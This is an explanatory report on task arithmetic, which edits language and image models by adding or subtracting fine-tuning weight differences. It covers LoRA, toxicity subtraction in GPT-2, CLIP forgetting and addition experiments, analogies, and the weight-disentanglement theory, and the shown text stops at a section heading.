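# Task arithmetic: steering language models by adding and subtracting weight differences, and the limits of averaged edits

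## Fine-tuning, weight differences and the edit rule

Task arithmetic changes the behaviour of a trained neural network by adding numbers to its weights. The numbers come from subtracting the weights of one version of the network from the corresponding weights of a later version, usually one that has had extra training on some task. Adding these differences to a model tends to strengthen whatever the extra training taught, and subtracting them tends to weaken it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method and its notation in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), where its uses included making a language model write less toxic text.

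Most of the appeal of editing a model with weight differences is that it takes little computation. Applying an edit takes one round of addition over the weights, with no further training. The edited model is the same size as the original, so it needs no extra memory or computation when it runs. However, choosing how strongly to apply the edit usually takes some held-out test data, and someone must first have done the training that produced the weight difference. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that for every new character trait, the editor first needs a second copy of the model that already shows the trait. The savings therefore come from reuse, because anyone who has the weight difference can add, subtract, rescale or combine it without repeating the training.

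### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the last list into probabilities for the next fragment of text. The *weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine what each layer computes. Most of them are in large matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute anew for each input.

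Developers train such a model in stages. *Pretraining* starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts text well across a very large, general collection. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the pretrained weights further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as legal summaries or dialogues in which an assistant follows instructions. A *checkpoint* is a set of weights saved at any point during training.

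Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes more memory and storage as models grow. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, and its checkpoint takes up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that trains far fewer weights, and many later experiments in task arithmetic use it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W₀. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx for an input x, with a fixed scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

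B and A save space because they are thin. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows (a *rank* of 4), together they hold about 98,000. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer at that rank, which cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A *LoRA adapter* is this stored pair of matrices. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and keep the sum, so the model runs as fast as before. The user can later subtract BA to recover W₀, then add the product for another task. This is a simple kind of weight arithmetic, although Hu and colleagues meant it only for switching between tasks.

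### The edit rule by hand

Write all the weights of a model as one long list, θ. Let θ_pre be the list before fine-tuning and θ_ft the list after it. The *task vector* is the difference, taken element by element:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

The edit rule adds a multiple of it to a model:

θ_new = θ + λτ

The *coefficient* λ sets the strength and sign of the edit. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing values on held-out data. The model θ that receives the edit is often θ_pre, but the rule allows any model with the same architecture.

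Take a model with only three weights. Before fine-tuning they are (0.50, −0.20, 1.00) and afterwards (0.70, −0.20, 0.60), so the task vector is (0.20, 0, −0.40). Suppose the model multiplies each of three input numbers by its weight and adds up the products. Applying the task vector to the starting model then gives:

| λ | Edited weights | Output for the input (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (0.50, −0.20, 1.00) | 1.30 |
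| 0.5 | (0.60, −0.20, 0.80) | 1.20 |
| 1 | (0.70, −0.20, 0.60) | 1.10 |
| −1 | (0.30, −0.20, 1.40) | 1.50 |

With λ = 1 the rule returns the fine-tuned model exactly. This is true by definition and so is no evidence that the method works. With λ = 0.5 the model stops halfway between the two checkpoints. With λ = −1 it moves the same distance in the opposite direction, to a point beyond the start: the third weight is now 1.40, although fine-tuning only ever took it from 1.00 down to 0.60. Ilharco and colleagues call this extrapolation, and the practice of subtracting a task vector to weaken a behaviour *negation*. Nothing in the algebra guarantees that weights on the far side of the start produce the opposite behaviour, or even a working model. That is a question for experiments. (Subtracting τ from the *fine-tuned* model is much less adventurous, since it only undoes the fine-tuning.)

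The toy model also makes the edit's effect look more predictable than it is in a real network. Its output changes in proportion to λ because the model has a single layer that only multiplies and adds. A real network has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so half the edit may not give half the effect.

A *delta* is the difference between any two sets of weights for the same architecture. A task vector is the delta from before to after fine-tuning. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) instead uses the delta between two models fine-tuned on the same task, one in the ordinary way and the other under simulated rounding of its weights to very few bits. This delta captures tolerance to rounding, and ideally the task itself cancels out. Adding it to models for other tasks often made them more tolerant too.

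### Which models can take the edit

The two checkpoints and the model that receives the edit must have the same architecture, including the shape of every matrix; otherwise the element-wise arithmetic is undefined. In the standard case they also share a starting checkpoint. Ilharco and colleagues worked only with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, a condition many models meet. They counted over 3,000 public models that started from a single checkpoint of the language model BERT. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for combining networks, Song and Zheng (2026) consider the shared start perhaps the most critical condition for success.

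Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. A unit's position is therefore arbitrary and depends on the random seed of the training run. Two independently trained networks may hold the same feature at different positions, so subtracting their weights position by position can compare unrelated quantities.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimated that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109 equivalent arrangements of its units. They also devised algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's.

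Fine-tuning from a common start avoids the problem as long as it does not reshuffle the units, which practitioners had assumed it does not. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* proves, for the image models and optimiser it studies, that under mild conditions two fine-tuning runs from the same start end with their units in mismatched orders only for a set of starting points with probability zero. This makes the subtraction meaningful, but the resulting edit may still not be useful.

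Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, measured how well task vectors transfer between two image models with identical architecture but different pretraining data. Over eight classification tasks, the second model scored 60.31% without any edit and 92.32% after its own fine-tuning. Adding the first model's task vectors raised its score to 60.60%, a gain of about 0.3 points, compared with 32 from fine-tuning. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) likewise reports that plain addition between differently pretrained image models leaves accuracy close to that of the unedited model.

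Converting the task vector can recover part of the lost accuracy. Rinaldi and colleagues run the same inputs through both models, find the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, and rotate the task vector the same way. With 20 examples per class, this recovered 15 of the 32 points. The same procedure transfers edits between models of different widths, whereas padding the task vector with zeros to make it fit slightly lowered accuracy. Conversion therefore relaxes both requirements, but the plain edit rule still depends on them.

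For language models, the practical use is to carry fine-tuning over to a new release of the same model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the weight difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.0, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, and added it to the pretrained Llama 3.1. The score on a test of following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On school mathematics, the edited model scored 79.8%, below the official version's 86.5%.

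A controlled experiment in the same work suggests that deltas transfer better between checkpoints that are close together. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of one model, OLMo 2, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and moved the deltas between them. The fourth checkpoint, from the middle of the second training stage, solved 64.5% of the school problems without a delta. With the delta of the fifth, from 6,000 training steps later, it solved 72.9%, close to the 75.7% it reached with direct fine-tuning. With the delta of the first, from early in the first stage, it solved only 27.5%. Scrambled units are probably not the explanation, since all five checkpoints come from the same training run. The early and late checkpoints had drifted too far apart for an update learned at one to suit the other. Sharing a starting checkpoint is therefore safest, though an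 edit may still work if the checkpoints differ slightly, and can do real harm if they differ a lot.

### Vectors of activations

The term "task vector" also has a second meaning. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) studied how a model infers a rule from a few worked examples in its prompt, such as fruits paired with their colours. They read out the activations at one position in a middle layer, inserted them into a run whose prompt had no examples, and kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples had given. They called those activations a task vector, acknowledging in a footnote that Ilharco had already used the name and that "we overload the term". The second meaning remains in use, for example in the title of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). In task arithmetic, and in the rest of this report, the term means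 a difference of weights.

A *steering vector* is also a vector of activations, and its purpose is much closer to that of a weight edit. While the model runs, added code changes the activations h at a chosen layer to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. *Persona Matters* (2026) does this at one layer near the middle of each model to steer it towards or away from traits such as evil. A common choice for v, which Perin and colleagues also use, is the average activation over responses that show a trait minus the average over responses that do not. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model behaves as it originally did once the code stops adding v, whereas a weight edit is saved in the model's file and needs no special code to run.

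A weight edit also differs from steering in that its effect can vary in size and even in sign from one input to another. The edit adds the same numbers to the weights for every input, but the inputs multiply those numbers. In the three-weight model with λ = 1, the edit changes the output by −0.20 for the input (1, 1, 1), by +0.20 for (1, 1, 0), and not at all for (0, 1, 0). Steering would add the same amount in all three cases, at least at the layer where it acts.

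### The global centroid edit

Someone who has many deltas for the same behaviour, from different datasets or random seeds, may want a single edit out of them. The obvious move is to average:

τ̄ = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

and then to apply θ_new = θ + λτ̄ to the whole model, whatever the prompt. A variant averages two groups of deltas, say from models fine-tuned to flatter and from models fine-tuned to be blunt, and uses the difference between the two averages. "Global centroid edit" is a descriptive label for both forms rather than a standard term. A centroid is the mean position of a set of points, and "global" signals that one edit serves every input.

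Some related edits do have standard names. If all the models started from θ_pre, applying τ̄ to θ_pre with λ = 1 gives the plain average of the fine-tuned models, which Song and Zheng list as uniform weight averaging, the most basic way to merge networks. Ilharco and colleagues combined skills by adding task vectors. Their sum points in the same direction as their average, so only the coefficient differs. For example, adding eight task vectors with λ = 0.3 each makes the same edit as applying their average with λ = 2.4. In the two-group variant, the shared starting weights cancel, leaving the mean of one set of fine-tuned models minus the mean of the other.

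The edit averages in two ways, and each can go wrong separately. The first average is over fine-tuned models, which merges N deltas into one and shrinks whatever differs among them. The second is over inputs, and it occurs even when N is 1. Fine-tuning looks for one set of weights that does best across all its training examples combined, so a single task vector is already a compromise among them. The edit rule then applies that compromise to prompts that might have needed different changes. Collecting more models doesn't address this second problem, but choosing an edit to fit each prompt would. LoRA allows this. Hu and colleagues point out that a user who can accept some delay may keep the adapters separate from the weights and pick one for each input.

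## Subtraction, addition and analogy in the original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector to remove a behaviour, added several to combine skills, and mixed additions with subtractions to handle a task that lacked labelled training data. They worked with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that continues the text it is given; T5, a language model that turns an input text into an output text; and CLIP, an image model that picks the written label that best fits a picture.

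A subtraction experiment needs to measure both the behaviour the edit should remove and performance on a *control task*, which the edit should leave alone. Without the control, an edit that wrecked the model would look like a success, because the model would lose the unwanted behaviour along with its other abilities.

### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

Civil Comments is a public collection of online comments with toxicity scores from 0 to 1. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for five passes through the comments that scored above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They had each version of the model generate 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial", a phrase chosen to draw out toxic text, and used a classifier called Detoxify to label which continuations were toxic.

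The control was perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely next fragments.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
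| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

Subtraction cut toxic outputs from about 48 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. The last three rows are baselines that each address a different doubt about this result.

The random vector was noise, scaled in each layer to the length of the task vector there. It had no effect, so the drop in toxicity depended on the direction of the edit and not just its size. Fine-tuning on comments that scored below 0.2 tested whether ordinary extra training on polite text would work as well. It helped, but it left more than twice as many toxic outputs as subtracting the task vector did, and it reduced fluency slightly more.

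Gradient ascent is training in reverse: it adjusts the weights to make the toxic comments *less* likely. It removed every toxic output and destroyed the model in the process. This mostly shows why nobody should read the toxicity column alone. (Detoxify also gave the ruined GPT-2 Large an average toxicity score of 0.45, against 0.06 for the original, while classing none of its outputs as toxic. For the two smaller GPT-2 models, ruined in the same way, the average was 0.00. The classifier's scores probably mean very little on broken text.)

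The small loss of fluency is less of a finding than it looks, because Ilharco and colleagues set a limit on it in advance. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The reported rise is exactly 0.5. The experiment's finding is how much toxicity could be removed within that limit.

Subtraction reduced toxicity more in larger models. The share of toxic outputs fell by about a third in GPT-2 Small (from 3.7% to 2.5%), by more than half in GPT-2 Medium (from 4.3% to 1.8%) and by five-sixths in GPT-2 Large. A second test used a different classifier and 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings taken from natural text. The trend was similar, although a good deal of toxicity remained on the 1,200 hardest prompts.

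### Subtracting skills from image classifiers

The image experiments are a stronger test because measuring accuracy doesn't require a toxicity classifier. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight datasets, including car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They subtracted each task vector in turn and used ImageNet, a standard set of everyday photographs, as the control. They chose the largest coefficient that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

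Subtracting task vectors from the largest model, CLIP ViT-L/14, lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. The random vector happened to lower ImageNet accuracy to the same 72.9%, but it lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks only to 60.9%. For the same loss of ImageNet accuracy, the task vectors therefore reduced accuracy on the targeted tasks by 45.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the random vector. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't allow this comparison because the random vector did no measurable damage there.

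Ilharco and colleagues call this forgetting, but some of the edited models seem to have kept part of the skill. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits and from 58.6% to 6.7% on photographed house numbers. With ten digits to choose from, a model that had lost the skill completely would still guess right about 10% of the time. To score well below that, the edited model must still tell the digits apart to some degree and avoid the correct label. This matters a lot if the goal is to remove the underlying knowledge, but not if the goal is only to remove the behaviour.

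The effect also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on scene recognition fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that subtraction worked less well on scenes and cars because they overlap with ImageNet, but removing the overlapping classes from the control barely changed the result. The accuracy gained from the original fine-tuning was a better predictor of the effect. Subtraction lowered accuracy less on tasks where fine-tuning had added little, such as recognising celebrities.

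They conclude from this that negation works worst on a model that already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly. Fine-tuning such a model on more of the same behaviour teaches it little, so the direction of the task vector has little to do with the behaviour. This is awkward because strong existing behaviours are the ones a developer would most want to remove.

For those cases, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* recommends returning to gradient ascent at partial strength, moving only part of the way from the original model towards the one that gradient ascent had ruined. In the image experiments, this gave better trade-offs between the target and control tasks than subtraction did. So although gradient ascent does very badly in the main results, it beats the proposed method, at least for images, when its coefficient is tuned too.

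### Adding task vectors

To combine skills, Ilharco and colleagues added together the task vectors of several fine-tuned models, scaled the sum by a single coefficient, and added it to the original CLIP model. They divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned for that task alone, so 100% means the two were equally accurate.

Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy on average. With all eight task vectors available, the best combined model kept 91.2%, while a single model fine-tuned on all eight datasets together kept 99.4%. This gap widens as the number of tasks grows, but adding task vectors doesn't require gathering the datasets in one place or retraining from scratch for each new task.

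The method also worked on language models that other people had trained. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5 fine-tuned for tasks ranging from summarising news to judging film reviews. Models made by adding the weight differences from two of these versions kept 96.7% of specialist performance on average. Results varied more than for images, and some combined models did better than the specialists.

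All of these sums still needed labelled examples to choose the coefficient. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether choosing coefficients is a good use of those examples. They combined nine image classifiers, then trained the combined model's weights directly on the data that researchers normally set aside for choosing coefficients. With the smallest CLIP model, this training raised the combined model's accuracy by 17.7 points. Across their image and language tests, it beat every method of choosing coefficients that they tried, and in the image tests it did so even with one example per class. On the image tasks, training the original CLIP on the same data, without task vectors, also beat plain task arithmetic with tuned coefficients.

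The coefficient search performed better in one setting, with only two tasks and very few examples, because having just a few numbers to adjust protected the model from overfitting. Task arithmetic still gave a better starting point for training than the original model. But someone with enough labelled data to tune a coefficient well often has enough to get better results with another method.

### The best of 427 checkpoints

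Adding a task vector from another model can also help with a single task, if that vector contains something useful. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of text-classification tasks, and found 427 compatible checkpoints in a public repository. For each task, they tried adding each checkpoint's task vector and kept the checkpoint and coefficient that did best on held-out data.

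The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on individual tests. That is a small improvement for a search through hundreds of candidates, and the experiment lacks the random-vector baseline that made the subtraction results convincing. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the improvement came from knowledge in the added vectors or from trying many small changes and keeping the one that scored best by chance.

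A similar but much larger experiment includes that baseline. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 user-published LoRA adapters for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. They had 62 target tasks with 100 examples each. Training a new adapter on those examples gave an average accuracy of 65.7%. Merging it with 30 of the public adapters, using coefficients tuned on the same examples, gave 67.5%. When they replaced the contents of the public adapters with random numbers of the same spread, they still got 67.2%.

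So most of the gain did not depend on knowledge from the public adapters. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularisation here, keeping the model from fitting 100 examples too closely, although standard regularisation techniques did not produce the same gain. Knowledge did transfer when they used adapters they had trained themselves for closely related tasks, but the gain fell towards the random-number result as they removed the most relevant ones. The T5 experiment used full fine-tuning and added one vector at a time, so these results do not prove that its gain involved no transfer, but they do make half a point look like weak evidence of it.

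Addition looks better when the aim is a good all-round model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) combined growing numbers of fine-tuned models within each of four model families. Average performance under task arithmetic rose steadily with the number of models, and in three families, combinations of at least four models reliably beat the best single model.

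### Analogies

Suppose a developer wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. The unlabelled text of both is easy to get. Ilharco and colleagues combined three task vectors:

τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)]

The "text" vectors come from fine-tuning T5 to predict the reviews themselves, without labels. Their difference should capture what separates Yelp's language from Amazon's. Adding it to the Amazon sentiment vector should then carry the skill of judging sentiment across. They ran the test in both directions, on three sizes of T5:

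| Target and model | Fine-tuned on the other site | Analogy | Fine-tuned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and usually closed about half of the gap to a model trained on real labels. The gap was already small because a model that can classify Amazon reviews can also classify Yelp reviews fairly well.

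The tuning also favored the analogy. Ilharco and colleagues searched a grid of values for two coefficients, one for the sentiment vector and one for the pair of text vectors. The grid included 1 for sentiment and 0 for text, which gives the baseline, the model fine-tuned on the other site. The analogy therefore could not do worse than its baseline on the data used for tuning. This makes its six wins out of six less impressive, though the gain of 1.9 points for T5-base on Amazon is too large to dismiss.

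The original experiments also tested analogies on images. For example, adding the vector for sketches of dogs to the difference between the vectors for photographs of lions and photographs of dogs should give a vector for recognising sketches of lions. With 125 kinds of object split into two groups, this method raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as labelling a hundred training examples would have. Nearly all of the gain was on sketches, which improved by 3 to 8 points, while photographs improved by less than one.

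The most striking results come from the experiment with the weakest design, a small test modelled on the well-known word puzzle. Ilharco and colleagues built a "king" vector as queen + man − woman. CLIP could already recognise kings, so they used a new label, "something", and made each vector by training CLIP to attach that label to the matching kind of picture. Accuracy on kings rose from zero to 30%, 94% and 100% in the three sizes of CLIP, while ImageNet accuracy fell by no more than one point. But training the queen vector had already taught CLIP to answer "something" to pictures of people in crowns. They report no result for that vector alone, so we can't tell from this test whether the arithmetic contributed anything. The review experiment includes the equivalent baseline, so its gains of a point or so are better evidence than a jump from 0 to 100%.

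### Angles, learning rates and early stopping

Why might eight edits fit into one model without ruining each other? Ilharco and colleagues measured the *cosine similarity* between task vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal):

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

For most pairs of CLIP tasks, the cosine similarity between the two task vectors, τ₁ and τ₂, was close to 0. When it is exactly 0, adding τ₂ does not move the model forwards or backwards along τ₁. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* speculates that this is why task vectors can be added together with little interference.

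Two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also almost orthogonal, so the low similarities are unremarkable. The higher ones show that related tasks move the weights in partly the same direction. The highest were between handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and between the two satellite datasets.

However, weight vectors at right angles don't necessarily have separate effects on behaviour. Song and Zheng treat addition as relying on the assumption that the vectors are nearly orthogonal, and warn that parts of a non-linear network can interact in ways that simple vector addition does not predict.

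Ilharco and colleagues compared models edited by adding two weight differences with ensembles that averaged the outputs of the two corresponding fine-tuned models. Their accuracies had a correlation of 0.99, and the ensembles were slightly more accurate.

The results of addition also depend on how the specialists were trained. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps during fine-tuning, lowered the accuracy of individual models gradually but that of their sum much faster. A checkpoint that is accurate by itself can therefore still perform poorly when added to others. This is a particular risk with public checkpoints, because their users did not choose the learning rate. Ilharco and colleagues suggest high learning rates as a reason for the uneven results with T5. The random seed mattered much less. The researchers trained five models on handwritten digits and five on satellite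 images, changing only the seed, and all 25 pairings gave similar accuracy.

Task vectors also came close to their final direction early in fine-tuning, and the accuracy of models edited with the sum of two task vectors stopped improving after a few hundred of the 2,000 training steps. Someone who wants only the task vector could stop training early and lose little accuracy.

### From GPT-2 to chat models

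GPT-2 Large has fewer than a billion weights and no training as an assistant. It continues text, and some of its training text was toxic. Developers train current chat models to follow instructions, refuse some of them and keep a consistent manner over a long conversation. The GPT-2 experiment could not measure any of these behaviors. Detoxify scores the wording of a short passage, so it would rate a polite lie or politely worded dangerous advice as non-toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia measures how well the model still predicts encyclopedia prose, which doesn't show whether it can still reason or do as a user asks.

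Later tests on larger models suggest that these gaps matter. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) subtracted a toxic task vector from Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 51.4 to 17.3, similar to the success seen with GPT-2. On ToxiGen, which tests for implicit hostility towards social groups, the score fell only from 79.1 to 73.1. Among the control tasks, school mathematics held steady, but scores fell from 39.0% to 30.1% on a set of hard reasoning problems and from 41.7% to 37.8% on a general knowledge exam.

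*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier as the GPT-2 experiment on three models of about 7 billion weights. It measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a ToxiGen prompt was toxic. Subtraction lowered this rate from 78% to 58% for OPT. For Falcon, the rate fell from 60% to 52%, while the perplexity of the model's own text tripled. For Llama 2, the rate stayed at 58%.

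To limit the loss of fluency, Lu and colleagues capped each model's perplexity at 10% above the worst value from their own method, which for Llama 2 allowed a coefficient of only 0.04. A larger edit might have lowered toxicity, but with a greater loss of fluency. Both studies also propose a rival method, so their researchers had little reason to tune plain subtraction for the best results. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the improvement in negation from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large continues in models ten times the size.

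Lu and colleagues also tested subtraction on the chat version of Llama 2, where it worked better. For prompts about people with disabilities, a group absent from the toxic training data, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 26% to under 20%, and accuracy on a general knowledge exam hardly changed. But the chat model was still only continuing sentences for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), not answering a user.

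## Why weight differences can sometimes be added

A small change to a network's weights changes its output roughly in proportion. If f(x; θ) is the output for an input x with weights θ, then adding a delta τ gives

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · τ

The *gradient*, ∇f(x; θ), lists how fast the output rises or falls as each weight increases. A network with several outputs has a gradient for each. The dot means multiplying each rate by the matching entry of τ and adding the products. The full formula is the first-order expansion of f around θ.

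Where the approximation is good, much of task arithmetic follows from it. With two deltas,

f(x; θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · τ₁ + ∇f(x; θ) · τ₂

so their effects add up, and replacing τ₁ with −τ₁ reverses its effect. *Interference* is the part of the combined effect that the separate effects do not predict, and here it is zero. The terms that the expansion leaves out grow roughly with the square of the edit's size, so a larger coefficient makes the approximation worse.

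A predictable effect can still be unwanted, because ∇f(x; θ) · τ₂ can be nonzero when x is an input for the first task. If a delta learned from film reviews also changes how the model answers science questions, then adding it to a question-answering delta adds that entire change as well.

### Two tasks in a three-weight model

The earlier model, which multiplies three input numbers by three weights and adds up the products, has an output that is exactly linear in the weights, so there is no interference. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is the input. Fine-tuning on a single input therefore changes each weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, and a weight that multiplies 0 does not change.

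Suppose task A requires raising the output by 1 on its input, and task B requires lowering the output by 1 on its input. If the tasks use separate features, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), fine-tuning gives τ_A = (1, 0, 0) and τ_B = (0, −1, 0). If they also share the third feature, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), fine-tuning splits each change between two weights and gives τ_A = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and τ_B = (0, −0.5, −0.5).

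| Edit | Separate features: change on A | Separate features: change on B | Shared feature: change on A | Shared feature: change on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add τ_A | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Add τ_B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Add both | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtract τ_A | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The effects add exactly in both versions. With a shared feature, though, each delta cancels half of the other's intended effect, and subtracting τ_A to remove task A also changes the output for B. A coefficient of 2 corrects the sum here because the example is symmetrical, but no coefficient makes the subtraction affect only A.

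In a real network, gradients take the place of these inputs. To first order, a delta learned from some training examples changes the network's output on a new input only if the gradient at that input overlaps with the gradients at those examples. So two tasks can interfere with each other if they rely on the same weights, even when their inputs look nothing alike.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave the missing condition a name and a definition. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose no input belongs to two tasks. A model has *weight disentanglement* for the task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T if

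f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; λ₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; λ_Tτ_T)

where g_t is zero for every x outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every x that belongs to any of the tasks.

On an input from task 1, every term except g₁ is zero, so the combined model gives the same output as a model with only λ₁τ₁ added. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, only g₀ remains, so the combined model gives the same output as the original model.

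The definition does not require any g_t to be linear, so doubling λ₁ may not double its effect on task 1. It also does not require the model to perform the tasks well. The toy model satisfies the definition when the tasks use separate features and violates it when they share one, even though the model is linear in both cases.

Real networks satisfy the definition only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a pair of tasks falls short. Their disentanglement error is

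ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ_t E_x [ dist( f(x; θ_pre + λ_tτ_t), f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) ) ]

where t runs over the two tasks, x is a random test input from task t, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different labels and 0 otherwise. In other words, it counts how often adding the other task's vector changes a prediction.

For CLIP, the error was low in a region around the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. Larger CLIP models had larger regions of low error, which is consistent with the better results Ilharco and colleagues got from them.

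This measure samples inputs only from the two tasks, so anyone editing the model still needs a control task to detect harm to its other abilities. It also doesn't count changes too small to flip a label.

### Is fine-tuning simply linear?

Because fine-tuning often moves the weights very little, earlier researchers suspected that the first-order expansion alone explained task arithmetic. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this with a linearised version of CLIP, whose output is exactly f(x; θ_pre) + ∇f(x; θ_pre) · τ. If the expansion were accurate, task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning would work about as well in the linearised model as in the real one.

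They repeated Ilharco and colleagues' tests on eight image tasks, either adding all eight task vectors or subtracting one at a time, with the same limit on how much ImageNet accuracy could drop.

| Version of CLIP | Addition, ViT-B/32 | Addition, ViT-L/14 | Subtracted task, ViT-B/32 | Subtracted task, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary model, ordinary task vectors | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
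| Linearised model, ordinary task vectors | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Linearised model, task vectors trained in it | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Moving the ordinary task vectors into the linearised model lowered combined accuracy by 14 points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger, so addition in the real network benefits from effects that the linearisation leaves out. Yet the linearised model was better at forgetting with the same vectors. It also kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy under addition (81.9% against 76.5% for ViT-B/32), partly because that accuracy was lower to begin with.

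The clearest evidence that linearity is not enough for task arithmetic comes from an experiment with random starting weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearised ViT-B/32 models that had no pretraining. The effects of task vectors add exactly in linearised models. These models averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but adding all eight task vectors to the random weights lowered accuracy from 5.3% to 3.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning from random weights averaged 48.5% on single tasks, but the sum of its task vectors reached only 5.5%.

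So linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for task arithmetic, and pretraining seems to supply the separation between tasks. The paper leaves open how it does so, but a trace of the separation appears in the gradients of pretrained CLIP. The patterns that the linearised model used to learn satellite images were much stronger on those images than on pictures of cars. This concentration was far weaker in randomly initialised models.

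### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

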